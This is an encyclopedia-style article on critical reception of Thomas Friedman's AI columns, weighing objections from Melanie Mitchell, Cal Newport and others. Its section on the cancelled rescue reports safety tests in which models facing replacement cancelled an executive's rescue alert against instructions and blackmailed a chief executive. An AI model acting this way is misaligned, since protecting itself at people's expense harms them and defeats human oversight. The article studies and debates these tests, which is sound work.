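# Reception and criticism of Thomas L. Friedman's writing on artificial intelligence

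## What Friedman has written about AI since 2023

Thomas L. Friedman is an American journalist who has written the foreign affairs column of The New York Times since 1995. He has won three Pulitzer Prizes, two for international reporting from Lebanon (1983) and Israel (1988) and one for commentary (2002). His best-known book is *The World Is Flat* (2005), a bestseller about globalization. He has written regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2023. At first he presented it as a turning point in history, and later he argued with growing insistence that it is a danger the United States and China must govern together.

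Friedman likes to explain global change through a single image. He told a Carnegie Council (2005) audience that he had spent his years as a columnist going back and forth between the Lexus, his emblem for globalization, and the olive tree, his emblem for older ties of land and community. He later described the world as "flat" because the internet and China's entry into the World Trade Organization had allowed far more people to compete and work with one another across borders. In *Thomas Pain*, an essay for The Baffler magazine on Friedman's thirty years as a columnist, Fernandez (2026) called his 2005 book about the flat world an "ode to corporate globalization" and described incoherence as characteristic of him.

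Much of what Friedman writes about AI comes out of conversations with Craig Mundie, who designed supercomputers, later ran research and strategy at Microsoft, and sat on President Barack Obama's council of science and technology advisers. Mundie co-wrote *Genesis* (2024), a book about AI, with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Friedman has a group of experts he calls his tutors, and he wrote in *Welcome to Our New Era. What Do We Call It?* that Mundie has been his tutor on computing since 2004. The two are also friends. Mundie has served on the board of Planet Word, the language museum that Friedman's wife founded in Washington, and he was still advising Microsoft in October 2024. Friedman has told his readers about Mundie's ties to both the museum and Microsoft.

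### The Promethean moment

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Google executive James Manyika filmed a talk with Friedman. In *A conversation with Thomas Friedman about AI* (2022), Manyika wrote that they both saw AI as an inflection point like the printing press or the industrial revolution.

The first of the AI columns, *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future* (2023), followed in March. It describes a demonstration that Mundie gave Friedman of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model (an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer and act). Mundie, who had early access, asked the model to describe Planet Word in 400 words, then in 200, then in Arabic and Mandarin, then as a Shakespearean sonnet, and finally as a poem whose lines begin with successive letters of the alphabet.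 Each answer took seconds, and Friedman could barely sleep that night.

Friedman concluded that the world had entered a "Promethean moment". By this he means a time when new tools, ways of thinking or energy sources differ so much from earlier ones that "you can't just change one thing, you have to change everything", from how people work and learn to how they govern and fight wars. He counted several such moments in the last 600 years, including the printing press, the scientific revolution, nuclear power, and the personal computer with the internet. He says the present one differs because it comes from a loop in which machines sense, digitize, process, learn, share and act, rather than from a single invention, and that companies are building this loop into everything from refrigerators to fighter jets.

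Friedman supported this large claim with a stronger example than the poem about a museum. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's sister company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Decades of laboratory work had established about 194,000 structures, and in 2022 AlphaFold's database grew to more than 200 million predicted ones. Friedman also worried that private companies were developing AI for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear energy and built controls around it. He proposed "complex adaptive coalitions" of businesses, governments, educators, social entrepreneurs, moral philosophers and "competing superpowers", but did not explain how such a coalition would reach a decision.

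Six weeks later, on 2 May, he paired AI with climate change in *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes* (2023). He wrote that humans were opening both boxes at once with no idea what would come out. The column is more cautious and practical than the one before it. Friedman thought that governments had left social networks alone for too long and should not repeat the mistake with AI, but he also saw that different fears call for different rules. Someone who fears that China will win wants American companies to go faster. Someone who wants to spread the benefits widely might publish the code of AI systems, which would make it available to terrorists too. Discrimination and loss of privacy are reasons to regulate at once, and anyone who expects superintelligence (AI that surpasses the ablest humans across most intellectual work) to pursue its own goals will want to stop development.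 Friedman did not choose among these positions. He asked for careful, gradual regulation and said that it would not be enough without the golden rule and the other lessons people had learned in Sunday school. He also thought that AI might soften the effects of a warming climate by speeding up work on batteries, new materials and fusion energy.

In *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* (2024), published a week before the presidential election, Friedman wrote that artificial general intelligence was likely to emerge within four years. He meant a "polymathic" machine that masters physics, medicine, Shakespeare and many other fields better than any person could and reasons across all of them. Mundie estimated three to five years. Both forecasts run past the end of 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

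Friedman endorsed Kamala Harris partly because he thought the next president would have to assemble a global coalition to govern such machines. She had worked on AI as vice president and knew Silicon Valley. He thought Donald Trump was "intellectually and temperamentally unsuited" to the task and cared more about tariffs. Friedman's later columns repeat a distinction he took from *Genesis* between the engineers' task of aligning machines with human values and the governments' task of agreeing on what those values are.

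### Three ages and quadruple use

After Trump won the election, Friedman turned to China. In an April 2025 column, he complained that it had become politically safe in Washington to hammer Beijing (Friedman, 2025). He recommended that, with the AI revolution about to begin, American workers make things in America "in partnership with Chinese capital and technology". That column was mainly about industry. He made his argument about governing AI in September 2025, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, which is the longest statement of his position and has drawn the most direct criticism. In it, he called Mundie "a partner in forming our thesis" and quoted him throughout.

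The two men divide history into three ages. In the Age of Tools, from the beginning of humanity to the printing press, ideas moved slowly, like molecules in ice. The printing press opened the Age of Information, when ideas and people flowed like water. The Age of Intelligence began in the late 2010s with machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Intelligence, they say, now spreads like steam into every product and service. Friedman put the present at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, just below water's boiling point of 212.

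Friedman offered this rough scheme "purely for explanatory purposes". He ended the Age of Information in the early 20th century, with programmable computing, but programmable computers arrived in the 1940s, and his dates leave about a hundred years outside any age. In *Friedman’s world view*, the New Hampshire columnist Brad Cook describes a tidier version he heard Friedman give at a lecture in Florida, in which the middle period lasts until recently and AI begins the third. Friedman's main argument does not depend on these dates. He argues that in every earlier revolution humans remained the most intelligent beings on the planet and understood how their tools worked, and that with AI neither will be true. Mundie goes further and describes the superintelligent machine as a new species.

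Friedman coined the term "quadruple use", which rests on the same idea. In 2023 he still called AI "dual use", the usual term for technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A hammer, for example, can help build a neighbour's house or smash it. The owner of an AI robot can send it to mow his own lawn or to tear up the lawn next door, which makes two uses. If the robot can also decide for itself whether to mow or to destroy, there are four. Friedman placed this in the "not-so-distant future", but he supported it with a test reported by Bloomberg, in which more than half of the leading AI models cancelled a rescue alert for an executive who was about to replace them. Researchers dispute his interpretation of that test, and of his story that early models had learned to translate without anyone programming them to.

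Friedman wanted Washington and Beijing to practice "co-opetition", competing over AI while cooperating on rules against its worst uses. Every AI system would contain a "trust adjudicator", Mundie's name for a component that would check each action against laws and shared moral principles before the system carried it out. Friedman said that all this might prove impossible.

### From the Polycene to Claude Mythos

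Two months later, Friedman again treated AI as one change among several. He had been looking for a name for the period after the post-Cold War era, and Mundie came up with "Polycene" on the spot, from the Greek for "many". Newser's *Welcome to Our New Era* (2025) summarized the column on 10 November. Friedman argues that systems with two sides have given way to systems with many. Chips that once carried out one instruction after another now run thousands of tasks in parallel, which made today's AI possible. Countries that once belonged to one of two blocs now change partners from issue to issue, and a single smartphone chip depends on firms in half a dozen places. He concludes that two-party politics on a left-right line cannot handle such problems and that complex adaptive coalitions can.

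The label is loose enough to cover almost anything recent, from the mayor of his Minnesota home town to drone incursions over Europe. His fellow columnist David Brooks questioned him about it that December in the New York Times podcast *Tom Friedman Says We're in a New Epoch. David Brooks Has Questions* (2025).

Friedman's warnings became much more specific after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic at first gave it only to about 40 companies, so that they could repair their systems. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Friedman interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to write *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), and concluded that superintelligent AI was arriving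 early, "at least in this area". He wrote that if such a tool spread, any criminal or terrorist group could attack power grids and hospitals, which only large states and organizations had been able to do before. He and Mundie wanted governments and companies to control who received these models, use the time gained to repair essential software, and build protected networks together with China. Friedman wanted the subject near the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, planned for the following month in Beijing.

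Friedman returned to the subject in the week before that summit with *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), published in The New York Times in early May. He compared the meeting with Richard Nixon's visit to Mao Zedong in 1972, when fear of the Soviet Union had brought the two countries together, and argued that their common enemy was now AI in the hands of small groups. He proposed that the two governments work with four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance). He also revised his most famous metaphor, writing that the flat world had become a "fused" one, a word he took from the business philosopher Dov Seidman, and that nobody can unplug from it.

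Trump and Xi met again in September, this time at the White House. The heads of the largest AI companies were due to join them, according to *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), a commentary that itself called for making AI safety a shared priority. Friedman's column for the occasion appeared in the Argentine newspaper La Nación on 23 September as *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), or "Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry". He opened with Trump's prediction in February 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear by April, when the weather grew warmer. He argued that the two presidents should act on AI before a crisis forces them to, because by then it may be too late.

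On 18 November the Uruguayan newspaper El País carried *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026), "The great change coming in US-China relations". Friedman predicted that in 2027 both countries would fully grasp the scale of AI, as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat. In discouraging news for him that day, Trump, at a summit with Xi in China, acknowledged that superintelligence carries risks but refused to let international bodies restrict its growth, according to El Imparcial's *Trump rechaza que organismos internacionales regulen la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

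### What stayed the same and what changed

Friedman has called the present a Promethean moment, the Age of Intelligence, the Polycene and a fused world, but his claim has hardly changed since 2023. He argues that history has broken sharply with its past, that institutions built for the earlier period cannot cope, and that only a very broad coalition can. Mundie supplied the demonstration in 2023, the forecast in 2024, the word "Polycene" and the design for a trust adjudicator in 2025, and the plan for handling Mythos in 2026. Friedman also keeps returning to the golden rule, the Ten Commandments, and the idea that human power has outgrown human agreement about how to use it.

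China's role in Friedman's argument changed most. In March 2023 "competing superpowers" were only one item in his list of coalition members. In May 2023 he presented China as a reason some Americans would want to speed up, and in October 2024 he warned that it might write the rules if Washington did not. Since September 2025 he has treated China as the indispensable partner. His view of what Trump could do also changed. In 2024 he wrote that Trump was unfit to build an alliance on AI, but by 2026 he was asking Trump to make the central bargain and calling him "very wise" for reportedly considering government oversight of new models.

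The 2025 plan would have placed a moral referee in every AI-enabled device, but by May 2026 Mundie was asking the two countries to come together "if only on this narrow issue", meaning cyberattacks. This narrower request requires much less agreement about values, so an objection to the 2025 plan does not automatically apply to it.

Readers disagree about whether Friedman overstates what AI can do. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell says he does, in objections that appear in The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Readers also disagree about whether a columnist who learns the subject largely from one friend is a good guide for a mass audience, and whether the United States and China could cooperate in the way he proposes.

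## Whether the columns overstate what AI can do

Two computer scientists have answered Friedman by name. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies how machine reasoning differs from that of people and animals, published the post "Magical Thinking on AI" on 15 September 2025. Its subtitle presents it as a response to his recent columns, and Mitchell objects mainly to his account of how AI works. Cal Newport, who teaches at Georgetown University and writes about technology and attention, replied in April 2026 to the column on Claude Mythos Preview. He objects mainly to Friedman's account of how suddenly AI has become dangerous.

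According to The Decoder, Mitchell argues that Friedman credits AI with mysterious powers that really come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. She cites his claims that models picked up languages by themselves and that chatbots pursue hidden agendas. She says training data explains both behaviors and that both claims have already been debunked. The evidence on the two claims differs, so they are considered separately here.

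### Translation that nobody programmed

In Mundie's language story, AI companies trained their early models on text that was mostly English but included other languages, and "one day" realized that the models could translate, although nobody had written rules for turning English into German. Friedman took this as the moment when computers stopped merely following explicit programs and began to learn and improve by themselves. He also wrote that, with enough size, data and electricity, a leap in reasoning and creativity "would spontaneously occur".

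Such training can produce translation in a less mysterious way. Each time a language model in training predicts the next word of a text, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct word more likely. Suppose the text is a web page with a sentence in English followed by the same sentence in French. The model will predict the French far better if it uses the English sentence than if it uses only the preceding French words, so the adjustments favour whatever connects the two languages, even if no one has labelled the exercise as translation.

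Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for text of this kind in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used software to label the language of each fragment of text, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and searched those passages for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Only 1.4% of passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained a translated pair, but in a data set of 780 billion word fragments that came to more than 30 million pairs. Each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs, and the most common had over a million. Some passages put a label such as "French:" before each sentence, as researchers usually do when they ask a model to translate.

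The presence of the pairs does not prove that PaLM learned from them, so the team trained smaller models with and without them. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, a model with one billion parameters scored 12.5 with the pairs and 5.1 without, although passages containing pairs made up only half a percent of its training data. A model with eight billion parameters fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could still translate a little into English after the team removed nearly all foreign text, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suspect that it relied on foreign text their filters had missed and on similarities between languages that share a script. They concluded that bilingual text can "partially explain"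 translation in smaller models, and they did not retrain the full-sized PaLM.

These results count against the word "spontaneously". The training data contained millions of examples from which the model could learn the skill, though nobody had put them there on purpose. Mundie is right on the narrower point that no one programmed the skill, and he in effect attributed it to exposure when he compared the model to a child who absorbs languages from multilingual parents. Friedman was the one who presented the anecdote as evidence of a break in history.

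Mitchell's side of the argument also has a gap. The larger model depended less on ready-made pairs, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to match one sentence with another. So the data explains where the skill came from better than it explains how a model uses it. Mitchell would probably not disagree. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said that AI systems contain "emergent computations" that are hard to find, and that she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could take AI as far as it has.

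### The cancelled rescue

Friedman concluded that AI models were getting better at "scheming against us" and at pursuing hidden goals. His evidence was a 2025 Anthropic experiment that he took from Bloomberg. The models learned that they would be replaced by a model with different goals, and that the executive behind the change was unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. Their instructions were to cancel only false alarms, but most of them cancelled the rescue alert, and one called this "a clear strategic necessity".

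Anthropic itself used similar language. In its post on these experiments, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part, the company said that models from every major company tested had shown some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. It attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. It also said that it knew of no such case outside a test, with its own models or anyone else's, a caveat Friedman left out.

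Two months before her reply to him, Mitchell had offered a different explanation in a column for the journal Science, which also appeared in Chinese as *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (2025), or "Why AI chatbots lie". She described the blackmail test from the same series. The testers told a model to play "Alex", an AI system at an invented company, and gave it the goal of making American industry more competitive. They also told it to keep considering how its situation affected its ability to pursue that goal. Then they gave it emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace Alex, and that the chief executive was having an affair that would ruin his marriage if it came out. In nearly every test, the models threatened the chief executive.

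Mitchell attributes the models' behavior to their training, not to fear for their lives. Training on human writing teaches a model to produce whatever suits a character and setting, and one of the most common plots in science fiction has a machine attack people to save itself. Developers have also trained the newest models to write out a chain of reasoning before they act, so a model will write the character's thoughts as well as its actions. Mitchell's second cause is the later stage of training, when people rate a model's answers. People prefer polite and agreeable answers, so models learn to please, sometimes by inventing results. This second cause explains flattery and faked data much better than it explains blackmail.

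Anthropic raised a related doubt about its own method, saying that packing so much important information into a short space may have made harmful behaviour more likely. The company called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage has to go off. Similarly, a model given emails about an affair will tend to use them.

Friedman's word "hidden" fits the tests badly, because the testers gave Alex its goal and, in the rescue test, the models explained why they were cancelling the alert. One round of tests also cannot show that models are "getting better" at anything, since that would take a comparison over time. But the models did override a plain instruction, and role-play explains that result without refuting it. If a company connected a model to a real alarm system and the model cancelled the alert while playing the part of a machine protecting itself,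 the executive would still die.

Mitchell accepts that misbehaviour of this kind can do real damage, whether it comes from role-play or from eagerness to please. She wrote that the move toward AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may bring out more of it. She counts herself among the researchers who already consider the risks serious, and she wants AI systems to remain under human control and supervision. She disagrees with Friedman here about what is happening inside the AI systems, but they are closer on whether to worry about the behaviour than the title "Magical Thinking" suggests.

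### New species or new library

They are furthest apart on Mundie's statement that people are creating a new species. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell described an alternative that some scholars prefer, which is to class language models with writing, the printing press, libraries and markets as technologies that give people access to what others have learned. She thinks that chatbots' fluent use of "I" and the name "artificial intelligence" encourage users to imagine an individual mind.

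The choice of metaphor affects how governments approach regulation. They can regulate AI's uses if it is a tool, as they do with medical devices or car designs, but will be drawn to stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training, if it is an agent that may turn on people. Friedman and Mundie reason from the view that AI is such an agent. Mundie's first principle for an agreement with China was that only AI can regulate AI, because human oversight is too slow, whereas Mitchell wants people to do the regulating.

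This argument leaves Friedman's older and broader thesis largely intact. He lists the printing press among his Promethean moments, and it is one of the technologies Mitchell's scholars compare to AI. They too expect AI to transform society, but gradually, whereas Friedman compared the moment to water a tenth of a degree from boiling.

Mitchell's essay applies more strongly to his 2024 forecast of a "polymathic" machine, expert in many fields at once. She calls the abilities of today's systems "jagged" because they can be excellent on one problem and poor on another that looks much the same to a person. For example, when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, every model they tested did substantially worse. GPT-4, the model that kept Friedman awake in 2023, did very well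 on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included the earlier ones. Mitchell also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom Friedman quotes as an authority, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists; ten years later, there is a shortage of them.

GPT-4 belongs to an earlier generation of models, and the Apple tests date from 2025 or before, so neither can establish what the models of late 2026 can do. The radiologist example is stronger because it concerns the difference between a task and a job. A system can outperform doctors at reading scans in a test without being able to do the rest of a radiologist's job.

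Evidence from mathematics has meanwhile shifted in Friedman's favour. By the time of Mitchell's interview with Quanta Magazine, AI had solved Paul Erdős's long-standing unit distance problem by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Her host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, said mathematicians would consider such a step an aesthetic high point if a person had made it, and Mitchell agreed that it was creative. Solving an open problem is much harder to attribute to memorization than a good score on an old exam, because there was no known answer to memorize.

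Mitchell doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Much of mathematics is available as text for a model to learn from, and a proof is either right or wrong, but many questions in biology or even physics can't be settled so clearly. She compared the situation to 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and little followed outside chess. The comparison seems too modest, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that now do mathematics also write software and hold conversations. The Erdős result therefore supports Friedman's claim that AI will surpass experts at some of the hardest intellectual work, but it is not evidence that a model has goals of its own.

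### Mythos

In April 2026, Friedman wrote about what a particular product, Claude Mythos Preview, could do, and did not mention Mitchell's objections. He said the announcement was "not a publicity stunt", because technology companies had been talking privately with the Trump administration about the danger. He warned that criminals and terrorists could attack power grids, and added that children could do it by accident. He insisted that he was not exaggerating, and imagined a boy telling his mother that he and his friends had taken down the power grid after school.

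Newport replied the following week in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* People frightened by the column had told him they thought AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws was new, but earlier models had already done both. He cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 successfully attacked 87% of the known flaws it was given, while its predecessor managed almost none. He credits the study to IBM, but researchers at the University of Illinois carried it out. Finding unknown flaws is a different skill, but Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 of them, some decades old. Newport observes that the company said much the same about Mythos, with "thousands" in place of 500.

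On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%. Newport calls this solid, incremental progress and warns that developers can tune their models to a test. The failure rate also fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, but neither the higher score nor the lower failure rate measures how much more damage an attacker could do with Mythos.

Newport also cited security researchers, several of them from a roundup by the AI critic Gary Marcus. One researcher pointed out that the attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain common protections switched off. Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, tested eight older and cheaper models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight detected it. The head of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, reported that small models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis. The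 security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that nobody needed Mythos to find those flaws.

The experiment with small models is weaker than it looks. A reader commenting under the article objected that Hugging Face's head was only repeating Fort's experiment, so Newport had counted one result twice. The reader also quoted the report by AISLE, the company Fort ran the experiment with. AISLE had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. A system working alone has to search an entire program, most of which is sound, for the place worth examining. AISLE acknowledged that its results were therefore an upper limit on what the small models would achieve unaided. But it argued that well-designed software can narrow the search before a model looks at the code, and that both its own system and Anthropic's work this way. The reader was not persuaded, because AISLE had not reproduced that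 harder step with the small models.

The small models could recognize a flaw once someone had pointed them to it, which is less than Anthropic reported for Mythos. Newport went too far when he suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. His complaint about the evidence was sounder, because Anthropic had kept the model from the public and outsiders could check only the examples it chose to describe. Friedman repeated the company's figures without any independent test. The private talks he cited show that companies and officials took the matter seriously, but not how good the model was. Anthropic's announcement could also have been sincere and still served as good publicity.

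Friedman's boldest claim, that superintelligent AI was arriving "at least in this area", went beyond Anthropic's statement that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. A system that the best human specialists can still match is not superintelligent even in that field, and Friedman's 2025 definition was much stricter, requiring a machine smarter than any human could ever be and able to make itself smarter. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that no one knows how to build such a machine, and rejects the idea that models will get there by programming better versions of themselves. Mitchell is less certain. She told Quanta that her son, a doctoral student in machine learning, worries that AI will take over research in his field and improve itself, and that she did not know whether she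 would feel the same at his age.

The scenario involving schoolboys and the power grid is the least defensible part of the column. To shut down a grid after discovering a flaw in an operating system, an attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack, reach a machine that still has the flaw, and get from there to the equipment that controls the power. AI may make each step easier, but Friedman offered no evidence that anyone could complete them by accident.

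Yet Newport's argument is less comforting than he makes it sound. He concedes that language models had created serious security problems before Mythos. If older models could find hundreds of unknown flaws, and cheap ones can recognize a flaw when a person or program points them to it, then attackers don't have to wait for Mythos to leak. That makes Friedman's alarm about a sudden leap less convincing, but it strengthens his worry about small groups of attackers. It also weakens the first step of Mundie's plan, controlling who receives the most powerful models, because that step can't restrict models that anyone can already download.

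## Whether Friedman is a good popular guide to AI

The best case for Friedman as a popular guide to AI is that he asks who should control it in front of readers who come to him for foreign affairs, many of whom would never open an article about software. He presents control of AI as a matter for governments, like arms control. In April 2026 he broke off from writing about the war with Iran to tell his readers about Claude Mythos Preview, in the column first titled *Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026).

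He can also turn a remote problem into a decision that readers can imagine facing. In his September 2025 column, Friedman asked them to suppose that the best artificial hip is Chinese and that the AI inside it constantly collects data about the patient's body. He would refuse it unless the United States and China had agreed on ethical rules for every such device. In 2020, Trump had ordered the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or face a ban. Friedman compared the hip to TikTok and asked what would happen to trade once every product gathered data in the same way. The hip example explains more than his comparisons of AI to steam or to a new species. Readers only have to see that the maker of a connected device can learn from it and influence how it behaves, without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

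### Reach and praise

Newspapers in at least four countries outside the United States have carried the AI columns. The Nightly ran the one about the hip in Australia. An Omani paper published *Our new Promethean moment* (2023) a day after the original appeared in New York. The same paper ran *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026) on 23 September 2026. La Nación in Argentina printed *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* the same day, and it opens with the same quotation from Trump about the coronavirus. A week later El País in Uruguay published what seems to be the same column as *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA* (2026), or "It's time to sound the alarm about AI". Its summary says that the big American and Chinese companies are not being honest about how little they understand their own models. The Uruguayan title fits Friedman's argument better than the Omani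 one, because crying wolf means raising a false alarm.

American outlets also pass on Friedman's warnings. NextDraft's newsletter item *Restraint Constraint* opened with a long quotation from the Mythos column. Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘unrestrained ignorance’ is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026) reported on a column in which Friedman listed Trump's dismissal of AI risks among three dangers to Americans. The headline called Friedman an "expert", though he describes himself as Mundie's student. In his reply to the Mythos column, Newport wrote of "millions" of readers.

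These figures and reprints show that editors expect people to read him, but not that anyone who knows the subject thinks he is right. No public official, AI safety campaigner or AI researcher appears to have praised the columns in print. The warmest praise comes from technology executives who know him. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, introduced him in the *Tools and Weapons* episode *Thomas Friedman* (2022) as "one of the great thinkers of our time", and Manyika, at Google, called him a brilliant friend. Both men worked for companies that sell AI, and both spoke before the first of the AI columns appeared. The notes to a later interview, Coffee With Ken's *AI, China, Globalization and America's Next Era* (2026), credit him with influence on policymakers and business leaders but do not name any.

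Stanford University has come closest to a serious endorsement. On 20 January 2026 four of its research centres held a public discussion with Friedman and Mundie, moderated by John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of the university. Every seat was taken, according to Stanford University's *Fireside chat with Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie*. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies' *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) lists the institute as a sponsor alongside Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, its data science centre and the Starling Lab. In *Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie on AI* (2026), the Starling Lab, which develops cryptographic methods for proving where a digital record came from, called the two men and Hennessy "definitive voices" and presented its own research as the "trust layer" that the new era needs.

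The two guests also proposed a framework for establishing trust in AI systems. According to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026), it had become part of a new Stanford research initiative across several departments. Few newspaper columns lead to a research initiative. But the technical design is Mundie's, so the initiative is better evidence that his idea deserves study than that Friedman explains AI well.

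### The familiar formula

Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman*, a satire from March 2023, pretends to defend him against lesser writers. It calls his first AI column perhaps the most typical Friedman column ever written and says an algorithm might have produced the column's title. Its serious objection is that Friedman has one "Big Idea" and simply applied it to ChatGPT. The idea, as Jacobin describes it, is that vaguely defined, revolutionary things are happening faster and faster and making the old formulas useless.

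Friedman's own words support this, since he held his theory before Mundie's GPT-4 demonstration kept him awake in 2023 and gave him a striking new example of it. He recorded the interview with Smith in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed and about a year before the demonstration. In it he already described a new Promethean moment, a loop in which machines "sense, connect, process, learn, share", and complex adaptive coalitions as the only way to govern the result. He also called the world "fused", the word he would offer in May 2026 as a revision of "flat". AI came last in his list of causes, after sensors, chips, software and bandwidth.

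He would probably not deny this, since he told Smith that his seven books were really one book, looking at the same giant elephant from seven angles. His theory isn't wrong just because it came before AI, its best example, and he was discussing AI as a cause of social upheaval before most of his readers had used a chatbot. The theory's weakness is that it also fitted the pandemic, toy drones in Abu Dhabi and the decline of left-right politics, so readers can learn from it that AI is important but not how AI differs from the smartphone.

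When Friedman does give details, they can help. In the 2022 interview he described an example of a complex adaptive coalition. Amnon Shashua, the founder of the Israeli company Mobileye, wanted to test self-driving cars in Jerusalem and needed a rule for when a car had driven safely, because otherwise any collision could end in a lawsuit. So the company brought in Volkswagen, the city's rabbis and the transport ministry, and they wrote the law together. Friedman asked whether insurance rules for self-driving cars were a Democratic issue or a Republican one, and the question illustrates his point about party politics better than the word "Polycene" does. But he seems to have got the story from Shashua, whose company had an obvious interest in the rules for its own product. Friedman did not mention that interest, and presented the law as a success that China had copied in full.

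Other critics object more to his standing than to anything he has written about AI. Fernandez recalls his joke in *The World Is Flat* that nobody would be outsourcing his job. She thinks he was right, because he still has his column after twenty years of failed prophecies and self-contradiction. Her complaint is a reason to check his forecasts, but a poor record on globalization doesn't show that he is wrong about AI.

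Jared Yates Sexton's *The Tired Priests of Capitalism* (2026) responds to a video about AI that Friedman made for the Times that October. Sexton calls Friedman a priest whose real congregation is politicians and investors, and whose message is that AI is coming whatever anyone wants, so only its regulation is open to debate. Sexton and the promoters of *Coffee With Ken* agree about who listens to Friedman but draw opposite conclusions. Sexton is also right that Friedman treats the technology's arrival as settled. In 2023 Friedman mentioned people who would want to stop development, but he has never argued their case. However, Sexton is wrong that the message soothes the powerful. Friedman's September 2025 column quotes Mundie comparing the spread of AI to handing out nuclear weapons on street corners, which is unlikely to reassure investors.

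Friedman's name has also become shorthand for conventional wisdom. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, published by the news site Semafor, Shelly Banjo (2026) describes asking a well-read friend for good business books and getting a list written by the chatbot Claude, with *The World Is Flat* at the top. She worries that chatbots will lead people back to the conventional wisdom of twenty years ago, partly because developers trained them on text that includes Friedman's columns. One reading list is weak evidence, and Banjo criticizes chatbots without discussing what Friedman writes about AI. If she is right, though, chatbots now also bring his ideas to people who have never read him.

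### One tutor

The most damaging criticism concerns where Friedman gets his information. *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, published on the security blog flyingpenguin in April 2026, argues that a columnist who calls someone his tutor admits that he cannot judge what the tutor tells him, because he does not know the subject and can assess only how confident the tutor sounds. It also attacks Mundie's business career and his choice of Kissinger as a co-author, but neither would make Mundie's analysis of Mythos wrong. The post adds that American controls on chip exports to China contradict Friedman's proposal.

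Flyingpenguin wrongly says that the Mythos column cites no technical source except Mundie. Friedman also quotes Anthropic's written statement at length and cites unnamed "technologists involved" in the companies' private talks with the Trump administration. But neither source was independent enough to act as a check on Mundie. The column quotes no outside security researcher, and all three of its remedies are Mundie's.

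A specialist could easily have improved the column. As flyingpenguin points out, Friedman mentions none of the automated methods that security experts already used to find flaws, such as fuzzing, which bombards a program with random input to see what makes it fail. He also wrote that only private experts and intelligence agencies could once break into major systems. But the fear behind his example of a boy who takes down the power grid after school is more than forty years old. The post recalls the 414s, young hackers who made the cover of Newsweek in 1983, and the panic about teenagers with modems that led Congress to pass a computer crime law three years later.

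The charge also fits the September 2025 column, although Friedman uses more sources there. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, Dov Seidman and the Bloomberg report on Anthropic's experiment, but he relies on Mundie alone for the trust adjudicator, on which the whole plan depends. He reports that Mundie and some colleagues had used 200 fables from two countries to train a language model in basic moral reasoning. The experiment was small, but Mundie, who came up with the adjudicator, said it "showed promise". Friedman does not say what the model could do after the training that it could not do before, or whether anyone else had examined it.

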